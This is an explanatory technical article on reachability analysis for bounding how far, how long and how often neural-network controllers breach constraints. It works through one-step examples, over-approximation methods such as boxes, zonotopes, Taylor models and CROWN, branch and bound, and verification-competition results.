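# Reachability analysis for measuring the risk of mild constraint violations by learned controllers

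## Mild violations by learned controllers

Reachability analysis is a family of mathematical methods for finding which states a controlled system can reach, and from which states it can reach an unsafe one. Engineers use it on aircraft, cars, robots and waterworks, mostly to show that a system will stay within some limit. When a neural network controls the system, that proof often fails, and the system might still go slightly over the limit under some gust or load. Whether this matters depends on how far over it goes, how long it stays there and how often it happens, and reachability methods can help bound all three.

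The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *action* u is what the controller does in response, such as braking. The *disturbance* w is any push that the controller does not choose, such as wind. If time moves in steps, the next state follows from all three:

x_next = f(x, u(x), w)

Here f stands for the physics, and a *run* is a sequence of states x0, x1, …, xN that the equation produces. A *learned controller* is a rule u produced by training, usually a neural network. Many such networks consist of units that compute relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The controller and the system form a *closed loop* because the controller's action changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. Such loops are also called "neural feedback systems", "neural feedback loops" or "neural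 network control systems" (*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026). *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) mentions uses in aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots.

One reason to train a controller is speed. Model predictive control, a standard method for systems with constraints, chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026), which uses the nonlinear version (NMPC), the original controller took 2.064 milliseconds on average and a learned approximation took 0.0278. However, the approximation does not inherit the original's guarantees. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) point out in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that a small approximation error does not in general ensure that the controlled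 system satisfies its constraints or even stays stable.

### The network and the loop

Open-loop verification checks the network by itself, over a single pass, to determine whether the output has some property for every input in some range. Tools for this have become very good. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools in the field's annual competition settled all 186 questions about the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

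A typical open-loop property of ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and what the network commands in the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in a closed loop with a simple model of flight. They made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight. They still found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

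Conversely, a network can fail an open-loop property without the closed-loop system violating a constraint, either because the system never reaches the state where the network fails or because its dynamics keep the mistake from causing a violation.

The two questions differ because of feedback. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a faulty action goes back into the system, where the loop can amplify the error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems that are stable, in the sense that the effect of any push dies away exponentially fast, and gave them smooth, deterministic experts to imitate. They proved that for any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recorded demonstrations, the error in operation can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that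 grows exponentially with the number of steps. These systems were designed to be hard cases, and the same paper shows that demonstrations spread widely enough over the states prevent this exponential growth in error. Even so, the loop has to be analyzed when the error on the training data is low.

Simulating the loop many times finds some violations but misses others. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found about 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically as well, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten found none. The simulations also missed the collisions at the more extreme combinations of speed, which the reachability search found. Training can miss rare cases too. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports that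 a verification tool returned 14,917 separate regions of counterexamples for a network that had learned to drive in a highway simulator. It attributes them to worst cases being so rare during training that the network typically does not learn to handle them.

Open-loop and closed-loop checking have begun to overlap. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines the physics, the constraint and the controller into a single large network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check whether the system stays safe. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all twelve of its instances. Its systems have two to six state variables. Akinwande and colleagues still call scale the central obstacle to checking systems with the network sizes and nonlinear physics of real autonomous machines.

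### How far, how long, how often

The *safe set* is the set of states that satisfy the constraint. To measure distance from it, one needs a *constraint function* g, which is at most 0 inside the safe set and positive outside, and which grows as the state moves further past the limit. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use the example of a stormwater pond that overflows at a water level of 5 feet. There g(x) = x − 5, so a level of 5.2 feet gives g = 0.2. (They count the limit itself as a violation, which makes no practical difference here.) The *peak violation* of a run is the largest value that g takes along the way:

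Z = max of g(x0), g(x1), …, g(xN)

A positive Z is the depth of the violation, and the absolute value of a negative Z is the margin by which the run avoided a violation.

With g in hand, four questions about a system come apart.

- Can a violation happen? It can if some permitted starting state and some permitted sequence of disturbances give Z > 0.
- How deep can it be? The answer is the largest Z over all those starts and disturbances.
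- How long can it last? Count the steps at which g is positive, or add up the time.
- How probable is it? This is the probability that Z > 0, and it needs something the other three do not: a probability distribution for the disturbances, and for the starting state too if that varies.

An answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. A pond that overflows by an inch for a week affects the people downstream differently from one that overflows by two feet for ten minutes. The car study clearly answers the first question with its 14,917 regions, but that count doesn't measure how likely a car is to enter any of them or how hard the crash would be.

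A yes-or-no verdict also omits how close a safe run came to the limit. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* reports three runs of its learned controller, from three corners of the region where the controller works. Their smallest distances to the constraint boundary were 0.195, 0.658 and 0.00028, so all three count as safe. An engineer who saw only that verdict would have no reason to examine the third run more closely, even though a slightly worse sensor or a slightly stronger disturbance than in the simulation could push the state past the boundary.

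The probability of leaving the safe set does not measure how far outside it the system goes. Chapman and colleagues make this objection to earlier probabilistic methods by Abate and colleagues and by Summers and Lygeros. Those methods use an indicator function, which is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside, so every breach contributes the same amount however deep it is. One can write the older approach in terms of g by setting g to ½ everywhere outside the safe set and −½ everywhere inside, which keeps the correct sign but loses the depth. So a figure for depth means something only if g tracks a quantity that someone cares about, such as feet of water or degrees of temperature.

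Chapman and colleagues wanted to measure the depth of violations because, they argue, mild violations are inevitable in some systems and the task is to prevent extreme ones. A pond of affordable size, for example, will overflow in some storm. An analysis that assumes the worst storm at every step will find almost no acceptable design, although, as they remark, most storms do not cause major floods. Averaging over all storms can obscure a rare disaster, because the many dry days bring the average down. Their method takes a middle course by using the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

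Many everyday limits tolerate some violation. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish *hard constraints*, which must always hold, from *soft constraints*, which a system may violate for a while with some adverse effect. Battery makers set limits on temperature and charge, and a vehicle that briefly exceeds them to meet an urgent demand for power shortens its battery's life. Recommended speed ranges work similarly. A helicopter pilot in a forced landing may have to run the engine past its torque limit because the alternative is worse. For such constraints, Mballo and colleagues set a time budget that caps the total duration of the violation.

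A *mild violation* is a positive peak violation no greater than a tolerance stated in advance. If the tolerance is chosen after the result is known, almost any violation can be called mild. The tolerance has to come from the physical system, not the mathematics, for example from how much water the ground behind the brim can take or how many degrees past their limit the cells can withstand.

### A one-step example

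A system with one state variable and one time step is small enough to work out by hand, and it already has all the parts. Its equation is

x1 = x0 + u(x0) + w

and its controller is a network of two neurons:

u(x0) = −0.5 relu(x0) + 0.5 relu(−x0)

The constraint is that x must be at most 1, so g(x) = x − 1. The starting state x0 is uniform on [0, 1], and the disturbance w is uniform on [−0.6, 0.6] and independent of x0. For example, x could be the difference between a temperature and its set point, and the controller could be a cooler.

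The network is simpler than it looks. For positive x0, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives x0, so u = −0.5·x0. For negative x0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives −x0, so u = 0.5·(−x0), which is again −0.5·x0. The two neurons together make a straight line, and therefore

x1 = x0 − 0.5·x0 + w = 0.5·x0 + w

The controller halves the state, and then the disturbance acts. The largest possible x1 is therefore 0.5·1 + 0.6 = 1.1, reached when both the initial state and the disturbance are at their maximum. Since x0 never exceeds 1, the deepest possible violation is g(1.1) = 0.1, and it lasts at most one step because the run ends at x1. Calculating the probability of a violation from the two uniform distributions takes a little more work. Every violation in this system is mild under a tolerance of 0.1 or more, but some exceed a tolerance of 0.05.

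In this example, the network's action pushes the state down whenever the state is above 0, but the loop can still break its limit. This property of the network alone is therefore not enough to show that the loop is safe. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how severe a violation is. If the disturbance were ten times as large, anywhere in [−6, 6], the deepest violation would be 5.5 instead of 0.1, but the verdict would still be "unsafe".

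### What each method takes in and gives out

Few realistic systems reduce to a straight line like this, so the computed sets are usually approximations. An *over-approximation* contains the true set and is usually larger. For example, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) computes a box guaranteed to contain every state the loop can occupy one step after starting in a given region. An *under-approximation* lies entirely inside the true set. If a room can reach any temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, then 17 to 24 is an over-approximation and 19 to 21 is an under-approximation. With a limit of 23 degrees, the larger range would raise a *false alarm*, a report of a possible violation that never occurs. With a limit of 21.5, the smaller range would lead to a *missed violation* if someone took it for the whole set.

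Forward analysis takes a set of starting states, a range of disturbances and a model of the closed loop. It computes the *forward reachable set*, the states the loop can occupy at each later time. In the one-step example, the inputs are [0, 1] for x0 and [−0.6, 0.6] for w, and the output is a range for x1 to compare with the limit of 1.

Backward analysis takes a target set, typically the states beyond the limit, and uses the same model and range of disturbances as forward analysis. It computes the *backward reachable set*, which contains the starting states from which the loop can, or must, enter the target. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that the forward set suits a check of the whole system from one worst-case set of starting states, while the backward set shows in general where safety is guaranteed and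 where it is not.

A *runtime monitor* is software that takes measurements from a system while it operates and reports when a violation has occurred. Some monitors also contain a model of the system, which they can use to report a violation before it happens.

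## Forward reachable sets

Forward analysis computes the closed loop's reachable sets one time step at a time. As Li and colleagues note, computing the exact sets is generally intractable when the physics is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network, so the tools compute over-approximations. The largest value of g over these sets is an upper bound on the peak violation. The bound's usefulness depends on how much larger the computed sets are than the true ones.

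### One step of propagation

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a typical procedure. One step goes like this:

1. Enclose all the states the system might be in now in a simple shape, such as a box (one interval for each state variable).
2. Widen the box to allow for sensor noise, so that it covers every measurement the network might receive.
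3. Bound the network's output over those measurements.
4. Put the bounds on the state, the action and the disturbance into the equation for the next state, and find its extremes.
5. Enclose the result in a new shape and repeat.

Each operation may add states but never drops one. If the first shape contains every permitted starting state, each later shape contains every state the loop can occupy at that time.

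In the one-step example, x0 lies in [0, 1]. Over that interval the network's output lies in [−0.5, 0], and the disturbance lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. Adding the largest value of each gives

x1 ≤ 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6

and so a reported depth of 0.6, when the true worst case is 0.1. All three intervals are exactly right. The error comes from adding them as though x0 and u could vary independently. The network outputs 0 only when x0 is 0, and when x0 is 1 it outputs −0.5. A state of 1.6 would need x0 = 1 and u = 0 at the same moment, which cannot happen.

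This error is called *lost correlation*. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for it. Those methods first bounded the possible actions and then applied both extremes at every state, although a real controller would almost never produce both at the same state. The calculation exaggerates a real violation when the limit is 1. If the limit were 1.2, the loop would be safe by a margin of 0.1, but the same calculation would falsely show a violation of 0.4.

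Assuming the worst disturbance at every step also makes the results pessimistic. This pessimism comes from the disturbance model, so it would remain even if the sets were exact.

### Bounding the depth from both sides

Once there is a set for every time step, the bound on the peak violation follows directly:

Z ≤ the largest g(x) over all states x in any of the computed sets

With boxes and g(x) = x − 1, this is the highest upper edge minus 1. The sets also bound the duration, because a run can violate the constraint only at steps where the computed set extends past the limit.

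A simulated run gives a lower bound on the deepest possible violation. Simulating the example with x0 = 0.95 and w = 0.58 gives x1 = 1.055, a violation 0.055 deep. The computed set gives an upper bound of 0.6, so the deepest possible violation is between 0.055 and 0.6. If the tolerance is 0.05, the simulated run shows that not every violation is mild, and if it is 0.7, the computed set shows that every violation is. If the tolerance is 0.2, these bounds are not tight enough to determine whether every violation is mild.

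The gap between the bounds can come from a loose set or from a poor search for bad runs, and an engineer cannot tell which from its size alone. Here both contribute, because the true value, 0.1, lies between the bounds. Tightening the set requires a better enclosure or more splitting, while raising the lower bound requires a better search. Li and colleagues describe a common search method that starts from many candidate states, moves each one in the direction that worsens the violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. Such a search is called *falsification*. Manganaris and colleagues say it is effective at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

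Even a simulated violation may not be real, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. CORA, one of the main reachability tools, tries random simulations first. If one breaks the limit, CORA repeats that run with set computations to confirm the violation, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

Shen and Chou (2026) measured such gaps on larger systems in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those covered by 100,000 sampled runs. The gap was larger for an arm with ten joints, where the samples covered a range of 0.63 in one coordinate of the arm's tip and the computed range was 1.23. The true range lies between these two figures, so the computed range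 is at most about twice as wide as the true one.

### Splitting the starting set

One remedy for lost correlation is to split the starting set into cells, analyse each cell separately and take the union of the results. Within a small cell neither x0 nor u varies much, so treating them as independent introduces less error.

In the example, split [0, 1] into N equal cells. The worst is the last one, which runs from 1 − 1/N to 1. Over this cell the network's largest output is −0.5·(1 − 1/N), so

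x1 ≤ 1 − 0.5·(1 − 1/N) + 0.6 = 1.1 + 0.5/N

and the reported depth is 0.1 + 0.5/N. One cell gives 0.6, ten give 0.15 and a hundred give 0.105. The bound approaches the true value without ever reaching it.

Splitting also helped with Shen and Chou's arm. Using 512 cells reduced the computed range from 1.23 to 0.90 and increased the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables split, so ten cells along each of twelve variables would make a trillion cells.

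Everett and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting only the cells where it seems likely to tighten the overall result. Their procedure simulates a sample of runs and records the range they cover. It then picks the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond that range, cuts it in half and repeats. A cell whose computed set already lies within the sampled range needs no more splitting, because the overall set must cover that range anyway.

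### Errors that grow with time

Over many steps, the calculation feeds the spurious states back into the loop along with the real ones. In the example without the disturbance, every real run that starts in [0.8, 1.0] halves its state at each step. If the calculation again treats the state and the action as independent, it turns a box [a, b] into [a − 0.5b, b − 0.5a], which is 1.5 times as wide.

| Step | True range | Computed box |
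|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.063 | −0.45 to 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.025 to 0.031 | −0.731 to 0.788 |
| 6 | 0.013 to 0.016 | −1.125 to 1.153 |

For the first few steps the box looks harmless, because its centre moves towards 0 faster than its edges spread. The loop is very stable, and by step 6 no real state is above 0.016. But the box's upper edge reaches 1.153 at that step, so the analysis reports a possible violation 0.153 deep and makes the loop look unstable.

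Cutting the starting interval in two removes this alarm, but the error still grows by half at every step, so a longer run needs more cells. For a system with one state variable and no disturbance, keeping the box below the limit for 20 steps takes 333 cells.

Shen and Chou saw similar growth on a quadrotor with a learned controller. When they extended the analysis to five times its usual horizon, 42% of the trajectories ended with sets of infinite volume. Splitting on the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced that share to 24%. Among the trajectories whose sets stayed finite, the median volume was 18.6 times the sampled volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it.

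### What each kind of set keeps

Splitting reduces the error without removing its cause, which is losing part of the relation between the state and the action. One can also choose a set representation that retains more of this relation.

**Boxes** keep the range of each variable and discard every relation between variables. They take little computation, and the 1.6 above comes from using them.

**Zonotopes** keep linear relations. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1. Quantities that share a symbol move together. In the example, x0 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 covers the interval [0, 1]. The network's action is then u = −0.25 − 0.25·e1, and the disturbance is 0.6·e2 with a symbol of its own. The sum is

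x1 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 + 0.6·e2

and its largest value is 1.1, which is exact. Half of e1 cancels because it appears in both x0 and u. If a relation is curved, a zonotope can only hold a straight-line approximation plus an error term with a new symbol. These symbols accumulate, and merging them to save memory loses correlation again. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products and powers of the symbols and can therefore follow some curves.

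**Taylor models** approximate a function with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, sin(x) is within 0.021 of x on [−0.5, 0.5], so a simple Taylor model of it is "x, plus something in [−0.021, 0.021]". For a continuous-time system, the polynomial describes the state as a function of the starting state and the elapsed time. To find a wide enough interval, the tool tries a candidate, applies the integral form of the differential equation to it, and accepts it if the result lies inside the candidate. Taylor models can become large because the number of terms grows combinatorially with the number of state variables and the order of the polynomial. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones, so that their models have a fixed size and suit a graphics processor.

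**Linear bound propagation**, best known through an algorithm called CROWN, keeps two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it. The only obstacle is the bend in each relu. If a neuron's input z always has the same sign, the neuron is already a straight line. If z can lie anywhere from l < 0 to h > 0, CROWN uses

α·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l)

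where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backward from the output, replacing each neuron by whichever line is on the safe side, until only the network's input remains. Li and colleagues explain that the backward order preserves the linear dependencies between neurons, which is why it gives much tighter bounds than pushing intervals forward. It takes about as long as computing a gradient.

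In the one-step example neither neuron bends over [0, 1], so CROWN recovers u = −0.5·x0 and gives the exact answer. The choice of α matters once the starting interval includes 0. Take x0 in [−1, 1], where the true maximum of x1 is still 1.1. Adding intervals gives 2.1. Replacing the neurons by lines gives

x1 ≤ x0 − 0.5·α·x0 + 0.5·(0.5 − 0.5·x0) + w

which is at most 1.6 − 0.5·α. With α = 0 the bound is 1.6, and with α = 1 it is 1.1, the true value. Every choice is valid, so a tool can try many and keep the best, usually by gradient descent. This refinement is called α-CROWN.

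Everett and colleagues combined CROWN's linear bounds with the equations of motion, so that each extreme next state is computed with its corresponding action. Compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, they report a fivefold reduction in excess size in 150 times less computing time, partly because the faster computation left time for splitting.

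Combining methods can lose information that each method keeps on its own. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that used Taylor models for the physics and CROWN for the network typically converted the Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network, which discarded the relations in the polynomial. Their tool passes the polynomial's linear part to the network.

### Wrapping

Boxes cause a further error even when each step's calculation is exact. For example, a system with two state variables might rotate every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of starting states then becomes a tilted square of the same size, and an upright box must be about 1.41 times as wide to contain it. If each step starts from the previous box, the width grows by that factor every time. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

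*Wrapping error* builds up when the analysis encloses a rotating set in a new axis-aligned box at each step. Smaller steps can make it worse because the analysis encloses the set more often. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times too wide after a full turn. A zonotope avoids this error under rotation because its edges can rotate with the set.

Akinwande and colleagues suspect this effect in their results. Their tool, CLIPPER, outputs each set as a box, and it did worse than CORA on a simple car model and a navigating robot. In both, the set rotates as the heading changes.

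Wrapping the set at each step also discards the relation between one time step and the next. CLIPPER wraps at each step by default because doing so is fast. When the check fails at some step, it can bound that step as a function of the starting state and all the disturbances since, without any boxes in between. In Shen and Chou's comparison, standard CROWN, which bounded all the time steps jointly, gave slightly tighter sets than their step-by-step method but took about 100 times as long. Some of that difference comes from Shen and Chou's faster software.

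### Why "inconclusive" is not "unsafe"

A verification tool can return three answers. "Verified" means the computed sets meet the specification. "Falsified" means the tool found a run that breaks it. "Unknown" or "inconclusive" means the tool could neither verify nor falsify the specification. Akinwande and colleagues stress that an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe, because the check uses over-approximations.

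One benchmark in the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report tests whether a double pendulum stays within certain angles and speeds for one second. It does, but CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines CROWN with Taylor models, verified the property in 67 seconds by splitting the starting set into 225 boxes. JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models and zonotopes, needed 72 boxes and almost 14 minutes.

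An inconclusive result can still be useful for assessing mild violations. If the computed sets extend 0.15 past the limit and the tolerance is 0.2, the tool has proved that any violation is mild, even though it has not proved that the system stays inside the limit. The competition's result tables list only the verdict and the time, not how far the sets extend past the limit. That distance is useful only while the sets stay reasonably tight.

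### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes the splitting systematic. The tool computes a bound over the whole starting set. If the bound proves the property, the tool stops. If not, it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it cuts the set in two, adds both halves to a list, and treats each half the same way. The property is verified when the list is empty and falsified as soon as the tool finds a counterexample. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

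Suppose we want to prove, using plain interval arithmetic, that no violation in the one-step example is deeper than 0.101. With equal cells, this would take 500 of them. Branch and bound first cuts [0, 1] in half and finds that the lower half passes, with x1 at most 1.1. It then cuts the upper half, and the lower part of that passes too. After nine cuts, all ten cells have passed, and the tool has computed 19 bounds in total. Nearly all the work is near x0 = 1, where the worst case is.

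If the tolerance were exactly 0.1, the procedure would never finish, even though the statement is true, because the interval bound is above 0.1 for every cell that reaches x0 = 1, however small. Branch and bound works best when the true worst case is somewhat below the limit.

When there are several state variables, the tool must also choose which one to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, since that variable has the most influence. Their software processes tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. A tool can also split on a neuron, assuming that its input is positive in one branch and negative in the other, so the neuron has no bend in either branch.

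CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, extends this to the whole loop. It encloses the nonlinear physics between linear bounds, as CROWN does for the network, and joins the two sets of bounds over all the time steps. It can then split the set of states at a later time step as well as at the start. On the two benchmarks where the researchers compared these options, this reduced the volume of the final sets by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, using the same number of cells.

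CLIPPER's rule for choosing cuts never selected a neuron on the standard benchmarks. Because the networks were small, most of the looseness in the reachable set bounds came from the system dynamics. In the first pass over the car model, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could behave nonlinearly.

### CLIPPER against earlier tools

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse closed-loop systems. They converted every problem to discrete time, which changes how some of the systems behave and therefore whether some specifications hold. Four of the 12 specifications do not hold in discrete time, and for those, "solving" the problem means computing its reachable sets.

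CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, including 6 of the 8 whose specifications hold. CORA solved 8, including 5 whose specifications hold. An interval-based tool called immrax solved 7, and three other tools solved 4 each. CLIPPER solved every problem that any other tool solved.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Holds? | CLIPPER (seconds) | CORA (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | yes | 0.5 | 60.4 |
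| Cart with rotating weight 1 | 4 | 20 | yes | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight 2 | 4 | 10 | no | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| Cart with rotating weight 3 | 4 | 10 | no | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Car model (unicycle) | 4 | 50 | yes | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | no | 14.6 | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | yes | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | yes | inconclusive | inconclusive |
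| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | yes | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 30 | yes | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 30 | yes | 105.5 | 7.4 |

CLIPPER is usually faster, but on the rotating systems it has to split more to compensate for using boxes, and CORA is 3 to 14 times as fast. CORA also produced the smallest final set on six problems, and CLIPPER did so on two. The number of problems solved matters most to someone who only wants a verdict. The size of the set matters more for bounding the depth of a violation, and CORA's sets are still smaller on most of the problems it can handle.

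CLIPPER is fast partly because it uses looser bounds on the physics. On the car model, Akinwande and colleagues tried two finer ways of bounding the nonlinear terms. Both gave sets about 3.3 times smaller at the step they examined but took about seven times as long.

### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, several of which have more than one instance. The benchmarks are the continuous-time versions, so the verdicts may differ from those in the table above. In the table below, V means verified, F means falsified and ? means unknown. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool's results table has no entry.

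| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.12 | V 0.49 |
| Cart, stay in bounds | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 65.6 |
| Cart, reach goal (tanh) | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.12 |
| Cart, reach goal (sigmoid) | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.15 |
| Car model (unicycle) | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | V 4.1 | V 0.65 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 |
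| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | V 67.3 | – | V 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.39 |
| Airplane | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 |
| Attitude control | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | see below | V 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | V 33.4 | V 3,465.8 | – | ? 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | ? 95.0 | – | – | ? 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard | V 411.6 | V 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | V 2.3 | V 22.5 | V 32.6 | V 7.6 |
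| Pole on a cart | V 227.2 (smaller start) | ? 6.5 | – | – |

The twelfth benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with eight instances. CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same result on each, verifying three and falsifying five. JuliaReach was run on four of them and gave the same results.

The entries for immrax need caution. The tool models the network as acting continuously, but in the benchmarks the network picks an action at fixed intervals and holds it. This difference is why only immrax falsified the single pendulum property. For attitude control, its results table marks the property as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

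The names of the double pendulum's controllers are also misleading. The "more robust" controller failed and the "less robust" one passed, but the first had to keep every state variable within 1.5 of zero, while the second only had to keep them within 2. Readers can't tell much about which controller strays further from a verdict reported without its limit.

The two navigation controllers perform the same task, but one was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA verified both, taking 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Since both controllers are safe, the difference comes from how loose the computed sets become, and training can evidently reduce that looseness. Shen and Chou did so directly by penalizing the width of the reachable sets during training. The sets became substantially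 tighter, and the controllers performed only slightly worse.

The verdicts are essentially unchanged from 2025. The most notable progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the slower double pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Which systems remain out of reach

The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and its largest systems have 12 state variables. Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures "fairly simple" compared with some of the networks that tools can analyse in isolation. Even at this size, CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the starting ranges to a hundredth of their width.

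The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Everett and colleagues analysed a system with 270 of them, although they demonstrated nonlinear physics on a different system. The swarm with 72 variables ran for two simulated seconds from a small range of starting states. Most tools fail on the pole on a cart, which has only four variables. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so the analysis must repeat the control loop 500 times. CORA succeeded only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width.

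Spacecraft docking also has only four variables, and no tool has solved it. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct, but CORA's reachable sets grow too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target and is nonlinear in the position and velocity variables. The small margin is probably also part of the problem. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the benchmark allows a speed of about 0.403 and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so the sets have almost no room to grow before they cross the limit. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting velocities was half as wide, which leaves a much larger margin.

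Large networks are a separate obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system with only two state variables, distance and speed. Its controller works from camera images, so the analysis has to include a second network that generates the image for each distance. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the grid. The image-based experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

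## Backward reachable sets

Backward analysis begins with the states beyond the limit and finds the initial states that can lead to them. If none of those initial states is permitted, the control loop is safe. If some are permitted, the analysis identifies them, which a forward set that crosses the limit does not do.

### Why a network cannot run in reverse

For systems without a neural network, switching from forward to backward analysis takes little more than a change of variables. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, give two reasons why this fails for a network. First, a ReLU output of 0 can come from any input at or below 0, so a reverse pass produces an unbounded set. Second, the weight matrix of a layer often has no inverse. For example, a layer that outputs only the sum of its two inputs gives 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, and also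 for 0 and 3.

Because a network can map many inputs to the same output, the true backward set is often non-convex and disconnected, as Albool and Shoukry (2026) point out in *BernBRS*. Exact methods have to work through the network's linear pieces, which takes a lot of computation. Some researchers design or train networks to be invertible, but methods that rely on this would not apply to most existing controllers.

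*Backprojection* runs the network only in the forward direction. It bounds the network's output over a candidate region that certainly contains every dangerous state, then solves for the states from which an action within those bounds would lead into the target. Everett and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to find states that are sure to reach a goal, and Rober, Everett and How adapted it to obstacles.

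### The algorithm

For one time step, the algorithm of Rober, Everett and How has three stages, and a fourth extends it to longer runs.

1. Ignore the network and suppose that the controller could choose any action the actuators allow. Find the states from which at least one such action leads into the target, and enclose them in a box. These states form the *backreachable set*.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's action over that box between two linear functions.
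3. Within the box, find the states from which some action between the two functions leads into the target, and enclose them in a new box. This box over-approximates the *backprojection set*, the states from which the network's own action leads into the target.
4. Make the new box the target and repeat for the time step before.

The algorithm finds each side of a box by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers solve these quickly, but the system's dynamics must be linear too. Without splitting, each stage that builds a box needs only two linear programs per state variable.

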